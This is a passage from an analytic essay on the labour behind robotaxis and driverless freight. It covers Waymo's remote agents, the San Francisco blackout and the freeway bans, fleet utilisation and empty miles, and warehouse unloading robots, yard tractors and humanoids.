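| Dealing with crashes and police | A specialist remote team in the United States |
| Moving a stuck car | Roadside crews, tow trucks and sometimes firefighters or police |

Passengers took on most of the tasks that come up on every ride, and depots took on most of those that come up once or twice a day. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo listed the local jobs its service supports, including mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, service staff who get cars ready for passengers, security guards, and drivers who test the technology.

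Other firms employ many of these people. Uber looks after Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta and sells the rides through its own app. Waymo announced a contract with the fleet company Moove for Phoenix in 2024, and contracts with Avis Budget for Dallas and Lyft's Flexdrive for Nashville in 2025.

Some tasks did not fit this division of work. Support staff talking through a screen cannot fold a wheelchair or walk a blind passenger to the door, as a driver can. Waymo has used vans with human drivers for passengers who must stay in their wheelchairs. However, a driverless car never turns away a guide dog, which some human drivers do. A driver can also see that a passenger is a child travelling alone, which California does not allow in driverless cars. The state commission that licenses passenger services decided on Waymo's latest expansion only after its staff had asked for more detail on how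 the company keeps unaccompanied children out and looks after riders when service breaks down (CPUC 2026).

The best-known task that robotaxis still need people for is closing doors. The Jaguar that Waymo used for its public rides has ordinary doors and will not move until somebody has shut them all, as InsideEVs explained. Waymo paid gig workers in Los Angeles $20 to $24 to close a door. In Atlanta it ran a pilot with the delivery company DoorDash, whose drivers receive an alert when a nearby Waymo has a door open. Both companies confirmed the pilot in February 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Engadget's *DoorDashers are getting paid to close Waymo's self-driving car doors* reports that one driver was offered $6.25, plus $5 after a check that the door was shut.

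These payments attracted ridicule, but they need not cost much. If one ride in 1,000 ends with an open door, a $24 payment adds about 2 cents to the cost of the average ride. If one ride in 100 does, it adds 24 cents. The car also loses the time it spends waiting. Waymo and DoorDash told 404 Media that open doors are a "rare event" but gave no rate. Both companies expect future Waymo vehicles to close their own doors, which would remove the task. Waymo applied in January 2026 to carry passengers in its next model, the Ojai, a van with sliding doors.

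### Remote staff and the hours behind each ride

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the same day as its letter to Markey, reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time. They supported a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides each week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, but many of the cars are parked or charging. If moving cars average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent.

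Each request from a car goes to whichever agent is free, since no agent watches a particular car. The agent usually answers within seconds, and the car can reject the advice. Some requests are only to check whether the cabin is clean or empty. Waymo told Markey that in the vast majority of cases the car settles the question itself before the agent replies. Half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, where the centres also house the team that handles collisions, police and towing.

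Filling 70 remote assistance posts around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week, which comes to less than two minutes of work per ride. A human driver who gives two rides an hour spends 30 minutes on each, so remote assistance uses about 6 per cent of the labour it helps to replace.

The number of other support staff is a larger unknown. Waymo described its remote agents as a relatively small part of the fleet's support staff and said it brings "hundreds of job opportunities" to the cities it serves, but it gave no total. If each of the six cities it then served had 200 workers in depots, roadside crews and rider support, the total including remote agents would be 1,500 people, or nine minutes of work a ride. Each hour of labour would then produce 3.3 times as many rides as an hour of a human driver's work. With 500 workers in each city, a ride would take 20 minutes of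 work and the ratio would fall to 1.5. At about 5,000 staff in all, Waymo would save no labour. These estimates leave out Waymo's engineers and the time human drivers spend cleaning and refuelling.

Support work should fall per ride as the fleet grows, but the evidence on remote help is mixed. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile. Hubbard found in California's figures that there were 4.9 stops with help from remote staff per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The third quarter had 161,824 such stops, about four for every 100 rides. Waymo's and Hubbard's accounts can both be true, because Waymo was describing a longer period and counting every request, including those the car resolved alone.

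Other companies disclose less. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, found that none of the seven companies he wrote to would say how often remote staff step in. Tesla did describe a different division of work, in which remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. It said this lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

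Remote driving can therefore replace part of a roadside crew's work, but it needs a fast and steady connection. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, though they have since loosened this, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Under a one-to-three rule, an operator such as Baidu could save at most two-thirds of its drivers' hours, before counting the hours spent cleaning and charging the cars.

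### The San Francisco power cut

Sharing 70 agents among thousands of cars works only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for a response.

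The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number and agents fell behind. Some cars sat at junctions in streets that were already jammed, and Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 pm. Waymo (2026) later told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had driven in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo noted that ordinary traffic caused some of these. Hubbard's third-quarter total averages about 1,760 assisted stops a day for a larger fleet across all of California.

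More than 96 per cent of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, and people had to move the rest. Waymo's spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*) that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two more. SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, reported that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

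Human taxis have a driver in every car, so they do not have to queue for remote advice. When the queue at Waymo grew too long, part of the rescue work fell on the city, and Waymo does not pay the city for it. Any figure for rides per Waymo employee omits that labour. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials objected to doing this work, and Waymo's representatives agreed that first responders should not have to. But the representatives declined to give the city's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation.

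Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars requested confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the power cut, explained that the company had introduced these requests early in its deployment and was now adjusting them for a larger fleet. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, which suggests that many of the requests were unnecessary. By the end of January, staff could mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests would set off an alarm. Waymo reorganised faster than factories did when they adopted electricity or telephone companies did when they automated switching, largely because it controlled both the software and the procedures.

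Remote staff can also cause errors. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### The freeway pauses of 2026

Waymo halted freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into stretches closed for construction, and resumed them at the end of July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). In June it recalled thousands of cars for a software fix. The federal road-safety regulator counted 13 cases of Waymo cars entering closed stretches in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May alone (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026).

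The fix did not end the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's motor vehicle department restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, but it continued its service on city streets and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Nobody was hurt in the California incidents. The department has set no date for lifting the ban.

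Human drivers usually understand traffic cones and a weaving police car without asking anyone. This was a driving failure, and reorganising depots or contracts would not have prevented it. The power cut, by contrast, revealed a shortage in the organisation around the car.

The earlier pause gives a rough idea of how many rides could be lost. Waymo's California rides fell by about an eighth, from about 330,000 a week in April to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then passed the April level in September as freeway access returned. Part of the fall may have had other causes, such as weak summer demand.

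### Rides, miles and empty running

Waymo reports its California rides and miles to the CPUC, which publishes them with some parts blacked out. Waymo doesn't publish how many cars it has in each city, so productivity per car has to be calculated from estimates of the fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The third column below divides the California totals by 2,100 cars. The true fleet is larger, so the figures in that column are upper limits.

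| Per car per day | All cities, from Waymo's figures, February 2026 | California, using Bloomberg's fleet estimate, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 19 | 21 |
| Miles driven | 190 | 172 |
| Miles with a passenger | Not published | 90 |

A driver who gives two rides an hour would need ten or eleven hours to match a robotaxi's 21 rides a day, so one robotaxi does about the work of one driver on a long shift, seven days a week. This is a good result, but New York's yellow taxis once did better. Around 2014, when two drivers often shared a cab, the city's 13,437 taxis made about 485,000 trips a day, or 36 each. The trips averaged about 2.6 miles, so each taxi carried passengers for about 94 miles a day, slightly more than a Waymo does in California. The comparison favours the taxis because Manhattan is far denser than Los Angeles, but it suggests that removing the driver has not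 yet made a taxi busier than two drivers could.

At 15 miles an hour, a Waymo takes six hours to cover 90 miles with passengers, so its utilisation is about 25 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a lone trucker on the El Paso run. The law limits neither a robotaxi's hours nor a driverless truck's, but passengers mostly want to travel during the day and evening, whereas a trailer can move at four in the morning. Waymo met 95.5 per cent of ride requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, so a shortage of cars was not holding it back much. Bigger gains per car would need lower fares, longer trips or new uses for the quiet hours.

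Empty running is the weakest part of the record. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9 per cent of their California miles, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. Rides fell by 3 per cent while miles rose by 18 per cent. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that the fleet had outgrown demand, that cars were preparing for new areas, and that the freeway pause had left them badly spread.

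Data from a longer period support this. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analysed more than 86 million miles and about 14 million trips from the first thousand days of paid driverless service in California. Streetsblog California (2026) reported that about 45 per cent of the miles were empty, close to the share for ordinary taxis.

Ride-hailing cars drive a smaller share of their miles empty than Waymo's do. California's air regulator estimated that Uber and Lyft cars in the state had no passenger for 38.5 per cent of their miles in 2018. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, because a human driver's trip home with the app switched off probably isn't counted, while a robotaxi's trip to the depot is. Still, a driver who pays for fuel and earns nothing between rides has a strong reason to wait in a good spot. Waymo has less reason to avoid empty miles because it pays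 no wages for them.

Empty miles therefore hardly reduce Waymo's labour productivity, except through the remote help they need. But they reduce total factor productivity, because the car wears out and uses electricity without earning fares. They also add traffic, which delays other road users.

### Did passengers make the change easier than freight?

Robotaxis did require companies to reorganise their business processes. Waymo had to set up depots, chargers and remote centres on two continents and sign contracts with fleet companies, and by the end of 2025 it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. A conventional ride-hailing company needs little of this, because its drivers supply the cars, clean them and park them at home.

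Unlike driverless freight operators, Waymo did not need warehouses in other cities to hire night staff or sign a new kind of receipt. It chose the car, wrote the software, set the prices and could change its own procedures within weeks. Its partners, such as Uber in Austin, took on depot work for a fee and had no loading docks to rebuild. Waymo did need permission from regulators and airports, and by January 2026 it could serve five Californian airports, each under its own terms.

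Passengers also load and unload themselves. If boarding and getting out take two minutes each, 21 rides use 84 minutes of the car's day, while a truck that makes one delivery can lose four hours at its two docks. Passengers notice when they have reached the wrong address, and nobody has to count them or sign for them. They accepted work such as lifting their own bags in return for the ride, so Waymo did not have to negotiate it with each customer. Their mistakes, such as leaving a door open, usually cost little to fix.

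Robotaxis are more like a parcel company's runs between its own terminals than like truckload carriage, in that one firm controls both ends of the journey or the end needs no staff.

The comparison does not prove that docks explain why trucks are so far behind. City driving is also more forgiving of errors than highway driving, and Alphabet has paid for Waymo's long development. Waymo itself has had most trouble on freeways, where driverless trucks spend nearly all their time. A better test would hold the driving constant, for example by comparing the cost of support work per hour on the road for robotaxis and for trucks on terminal runs. No operator publishes the staff numbers needed for this.

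## Machines that load, unload and move trailers: can the remaining tasks be automated too

Passengers get in and out of a robotaxi by themselves, but freight needs a person or a machine to load and unload it. If robots could do that, and could also couple trailers and move them around the yard, a carrier might remove the driver without redesigning anyone else's job. This possibility is the strongest objection to the claim that the gains depend on reorganisation, and a practical version of Besiroglu's argument that capable machines can simply take a worker's place. DHL, UPS and FedEx have all bought or ordered machines for the loading dock, so there is now some evidence to test the objection.

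Most of these machines replace warehouse workers. Long-distance drivers rarely handle freight, so a robot that empties a trailer usually does work the driver never did. The robot helps a driverless truck only if the truck can leave sooner or arrive at an hour when the dock used to be closed.

### Robots that unload boxes

Many trailers and shipping containers arrive with loose boxes stacked from floor to ceiling. Stretch, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, is an arm with suction cups on a wheeled base the size of a pallet. A worker drives it to the open trailer and starts it. It uses cameras to find the boxes, and its arm sets them on a conveyor that extends as the robot moves further in. When the trailer is empty, the robot backs out and a worker drives it to the next door.

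Boston Dynamics' sales brochure *Stretch* (2026) puts the robot's speed at 600 to 800 boxes an hour. DHL's figures are lower, at up to 700 in its 2025 announcement and up to 500 on a page in its annual reporting (DHL Group). At a DHL warehouse in Columbus, Ohio, the robot managed about 580, nearly double the rate of one person, according to ChannelNews' *DHL Rolls Out Robot That Can Unload Trucks Twice as Fast*. At 600 an hour, it would unload a trailer of 1,500 boxes in two and a half hours, about as long as two people would take, so it saves labour but hardly shortens the truck's stay.

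The robot could help more at night, when slow docks would delay driverless trucks most. A vice president at Arvato, a German logistics company, says in the brochure that the firm can plan unloading for hours with no scheduled shift, although one operator still has to be there to put Stretch into a truck.

Stretch handles only rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps, weighing up to 50 pounds and with sides of 6 to 36 inches. It can pick up boxes that have fallen over, so it may still be able to unload a trailer whose load shifted on the road. If a carton has burst open, it calls a worker. Tim Tetzlaff, who runs digital transformation at DHL's warehousing division, says in Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics* that Stretch is not ready for a container of canoes or ironing boards. DHL also puts a light fence around the robot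 to keep people away.

DHL had ten Stretch robots in June 2025, planned to have 20 by the end of that year and wants more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require more than doubling the number every year. Boston Dynamics' customers together now unload about 800,000 boxes a week with Stretch (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). Twenty robots could unload about that many by working 65 hours a week at 600 boxes an hour, so either the fleet is still small or many of the robots spend much of the week waiting for suitable trailers. At 1,500 boxes per trailer, the weekly total is a little over 500 trailers, whereas FedEx alone loads tens of thousands every day in the United States.

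The clearest large order is from UPS, which will spend $120 million on 400 robots from the start-up Pickle, or about $300,000 each (Bloomberg's *UPS Buys Hundreds of Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push*, 2025). The robots work much like Stretch and unload 400 to 1,500 boxes an hour, depending on the boxes' size and weight (MIT EECS's *Robots that spare warehouse workers the heavy lifting*). Pickle says they can be used in existing warehouses and typically pay for themselves in 18 months through labour savings (Transport Topics' *UPS Purchases 400 Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push*).

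That payback depends on keeping the robot busy. To recover $300,000 in 18 months at $30 an hour, a warehouse must save about 128 hours of labour a week. If each hour of the robot's work replaces two hours of a person's, it has to run for 64 hours a week, which means emptying about 32 trailers at two hours each. A warehouse that receives one such trailer each weekday would save 20 hours of labour a week and take almost ten years to recover the cost. UPS hubs can easily supply enough trailers, but a small factory or shop cannot.

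### Loading is harder than unloading

Loading a trailer is harder to automate than unloading one because the robot has to choose where each box goes, so that the trailer fills up and the stack does not collapse on the road. Parcels are especially hard to load because they vary so much in size, weight and shape.

FedEx is trying to automate both the loading and unloading of trailers. Its loader, made by the start-up Dexterity, has two arms and uses cameras, depth sensors and touch to predict how each package will settle before placing it. In July 2026 FedEx extended it from a pilot site to its hub in Hagerstown, Maryland. Dexterity (2026) announced this without giving a loading rate or the number of robots, so outsiders cannot tell how it compares with a person. For unloading, FedEx has Berkshire Grey's Scoop, which removes parcels in bulk. In February 2026 it was still in a pilot, with the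 first production units due later that year (Supply Chain Dive).

Besides working quickly, a loader has to use the trailer's space well and keep the weight within each state's limits, as Talking Logistics' *A Killer App for Warehouse Robots* (2025) pointed out. One logistics executive told the publication that robots would not suit the way the company loads its trucks, and that the lost space would cost more than the robots saved.

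Suppose a robot saves four hours of loading work, worth $120, but packs the trailer 8 per cent less full. The wasted space costs $120 on a $1,500 long haul, which cancels the saving, but only $28 on a $350 short haul. Poor packing therefore costs most on the long routes where driverless trucks offer the most benefit, although cheaper driverless haulage would reduce that cost.

### Pallets and forklifts

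None of these robots would help with the drinks company's load to El Paso, because the cans travel on pallets. Automated forklifts already move pallets around many warehouses, using cameras or lasers to find the openings in each pallet and following a planned path. Working inside a trailer is harder because the floor may slope or have holes, the truck may have parked at a slight angle, and at an old dock the plate that bridges the gap to the trailer may be steep or worn. A pallet that has leaned over in transit usually needs a person to restack it.

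Walmart announced in 2024 that it would use 19 self-driving forklifts from Fox Robotics to unload trucks at four distribution centres. But the technology is not yet routine across the industry. Patrick Kelleher, chief executive of GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, said in August 2026 that his firm was still working with partners on fully autonomous forklifts (Brady, 2026, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*).

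Even a perfect automated forklift would not save the El Paso truck much time. If the load is 22 pallets and each takes two minutes, a person with a forklift fills the trailer in 44 minutes. If the truck is at the warehouse for four hours, it spends more than three of them waiting for a free door, a free worker or the paperwork. A machine can shorten that wait if it adds capacity at busy times or at night, but so can another forklift driver.

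Factories can load a trailer in minutes by installing conveyor tracks that push all the pallets in at once, but the warehouse needs new dock equipment and often specially fitted trailers. STIQ (2024), a market research firm, interviewed people in the business and found that building work and complexity reduced the return on investment, and that customers took a long time to decide. Such systems suit a factory that sends the same pallets to the same warehouse all day, but few other operations.

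### Tractors that move trailers around the yard

Driverless yard tractors come closest to replacing a task truck drivers do. At a large warehouse, a small tractor shuttles trailers between the parking area and the dock doors. Vision Systems Design's *Colorado Company Develops Autonomous Freight Yard Solution* describes how the start-up Outrider automates this. The highway driver parks the trailer and leaves. The yard tractor then backs under the trailer and hitches up, and a robot arm connects the air line that releases the trailer's brakes. One employee can dispatch all the tractors in the yard.

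Connecting the air line was the hard part of automating trailer moves. A trailer's brakes stay locked until a tractor supplies air, and trailer makers put the connections in different places and use different fittings. Outrider's head of hardware told Heavy Duty Trucking that modifying whole fleets of trailers would be infeasible, so the company built an arm that can find and fit whatever connection a trailer has. This is good evidence that the remaining tasks can be automated too, because the machine works with ordinary trailers and didn't need the industry to agree on a new standard first.

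Outrider's record is harder to judge. It has completed hundreds of thousands of autonomous trailer moves, but for several years people rode along as drivers or safety observers, according to FreightWaves' *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless yard operations*. Those tractors showed that the machine could do the job, but like Aurora's trucks with an observer in the cab, they did not save the labour. In November 2025 Outrider planned to start selling the driverless version in 2026 (Air Freight News' *Outrider launches first enterprise-class support for driverless yard operations* (2025)).

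If driverless yard tractors become common, a driverless highway truck could leave a trailer in the yard at three in the morning, and a yard tractor could bring it to a door when the warehouse opens. To take another trailer away, the truck would still need someone to connect the air and electric lines and wind up the trailer's landing legs. A yard tractor doesn't need the legs wound up because it lifts the front of the trailer. The site would also need a yard and spare trailers, so yard tractors would make drop-and-hook easier but not replace it.

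### Humanoid robots

A robot with arms, hands and legs could in principle do everything a driver does outside the cab, in buildings designed for people. GXO has gone further with humanoids than most logistics companies. At its site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Agility's Digit robot lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. Digit does this as routine, paid work under a commercial contract that GXO signed in June 2024 after a pilot. It has moved more than 100,000 totes there (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which have no legs, unload about as many boxes every day across all their sites.

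GXO's other humanoid work consists of trials and plans. Two more American sites should get Digit from early 2027 (EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026)). GXO also intends to rent up to 1,000 Apollo robots from Apptronik over four years, but only if the robots meet agreed productivity and safety targets in trials that start in 2027 (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). Apollo has reached 96 per cent of human speed in tests of tasks such as assembling kits of parts, but Kelleher has told investors that humanoids do not yet show a clear return (商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026)).

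The trials cover picking, packing, sorting and moving totes and cases inside the warehouse, but not coupling a trailer or fixing a load by the roadside. Kelleher told Brady that the ideal robot could both unload a truck and sort lipstick, and that better hands are a big focus of the work.

Some people in the industry doubt the value of giving robots a human shape. Talking Logistics' *Above the Fold Supply Chain Logistics News August 7 2026* (2026) argued that robots designed for one job are making more meaningful progress in logistics than humanoids, and asked why a warehouse robot needs legs when wheels are simpler. The argument is fair for a flat warehouse floor but weaker for the driver's remaining tasks, which involve climbing into a trailer or kneeling beside a tyre.

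### Do the machines work in warehouses as they are?

Boston Dynamics says it can install Stretch within an existing layout in five days or fewer, and the Pickle and Outrider systems both work with ordinary trailers. A warehouse that already receives cartons and has a suitable conveyor can therefore keep its building as it is. The main change is that workers who used to lift boxes now look after robots.

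For other sites, the freight and the building have to suit the machine. Talking Logistics' *Robotic Trailer Loading/Unloading* (2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 23 executives from manufacturers, retailers and distributors. Only one had a loading or unloading robot, at a single site or in a pilot. Of the rest, 13 were interested and nine had no plans. Upfront cost was the most common obstacle, named by 83 per cent, while 57 per cent named the difficulty of handling varied loads. One respondent said it was hard to make the investment pay in the beverage industry, the sector of the drinks company in the El Paso example. Still, 61 per cent expected widespread use within five years. The sample is small, and the survey predates the UPS order.

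Firms that buy the machines still reorganise work around them. DHL had trained nearly 100 people to work alongside Stretch when it had only a handful of the robots. Dexterity's announcement says its loading robots must fit how FedEx plans destinations, assigns trailers and organises maintenance and staff. One executive in the Talking Logistics survey warned that faster unloading would only move the bottleneck if the people shelving goods could not keep up.

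FedEx is also automating its docks as part of a wider redesign. Its head of planning, Kawal Preet, told investors in February 2026 that it would automate loading and unloading at thousands of dock doors in more than 20 American hubs (FedEx's *Investor Day 2026* (2026)). In the same speech she presented a plan to merge FedEx's two delivery networks, which should save $2 billion by the end of 2027 through better routes and fewer buildings. Those savings do not depend on automating the docks. Where the merger is complete, it has already cut the cost of pickup and delivery by about 10 per cent.

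### Who pays, and who gains

Parcel companies own the trucks and run the hubs, so they keep whatever a dock robot saves. In truckload freight, the shipper or receiver would have to buy the robot, while the carrier would benefit from the shorter stop.

The carrier gains too little to change whether a warehouse buys a robot. At the prices used earlier, an hour of a driverless truck's time costs about $18. If a robot released the truck an hour sooner at the warehouse that handles one trailer each weekday, the carrier would gain about $4,700 a year. A carrier with more freight than its trucks can carry would value the hour more highly. Even if the carrier passed the full $4,700 to the warehouse, the payback period on the $300,000 robot would fall only from almost ten years to a little over eight. Warehouses will therefore buy robots mainly to save their own labour, and driverless trucks will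 benefit only where those savings already justify the purchase.

Drop-and-hook gives the carrier much larger savings to share with the shipper. In the short-haul example, it saved $168 on a driverless load, and the carrier could use part of that to supply the spare trailers and lower the shipper's rate. But drop-and-hook saves nearly as much with a human driver, and many shippers have not switched to it. Carriers will therefore probably have to do more than lower their rates, for example by refusing to send driverless trucks to sites with live loading.

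At many grocery warehouses, the carrier already pays a hired crew to unload, and the warehouse could charge the same fee for a robot. Renting spreads the upfront cost, which is why GXO's plan for Apollo uses a rental model. Neither arrangement makes a robot worthwhile at a site with too few trailers to keep it busy.

### The work that no machine covers

Machines have taken over part of the driver's remaining work, but they leave out most of the ad hoc labour.

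| Task | Nearest machine | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Counting goods and noting damage | Cameras on unloading robots and conveyors | Agreeing who is at fault |
| Coupling a trailer | Outrider's arm, on yard tractors | Hoses and landing legs on highway trucks |
| Breaking the seal and opening the doors | None in routine use | All of it |
| Strapping or re-securing a load | None in routine use | All of it |
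| Changing a tyre or making a roadside repair | None in routine use | All of it |
| Guarding the cargo | Cameras and alarms | Responding to a theft |
| Settling a dispute or rearranging a missed appointment | Messaging software | Making a decision that both firms accept |

Pickle's co-founder told MIT News that people are "really good edge-case problem solvers" and robots are not. This weakness matters little at a warehouse, where a worker can walk over and tape up a carton, but it matters more on the highway, where no worker is nearby to help.

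A capable humanoid robot could ride in the truck and deal with such problems, but in the earlier example it would cost more than sending a crew. In that example, a load shifts once in 50 trips and leaves a driverless truck waiting three hours for help. The truck's lost time costs about $55 and the crew's wages cost $90, which comes to about $3 a trip when spread over 50 trips. On a ten-hour run, a robot that costs $20 a day to own would cost more than that, even if it fixed every problem instantly. It would be worth carrying only if trucks needed help several times more often, or if it also worked at the docks at each end.
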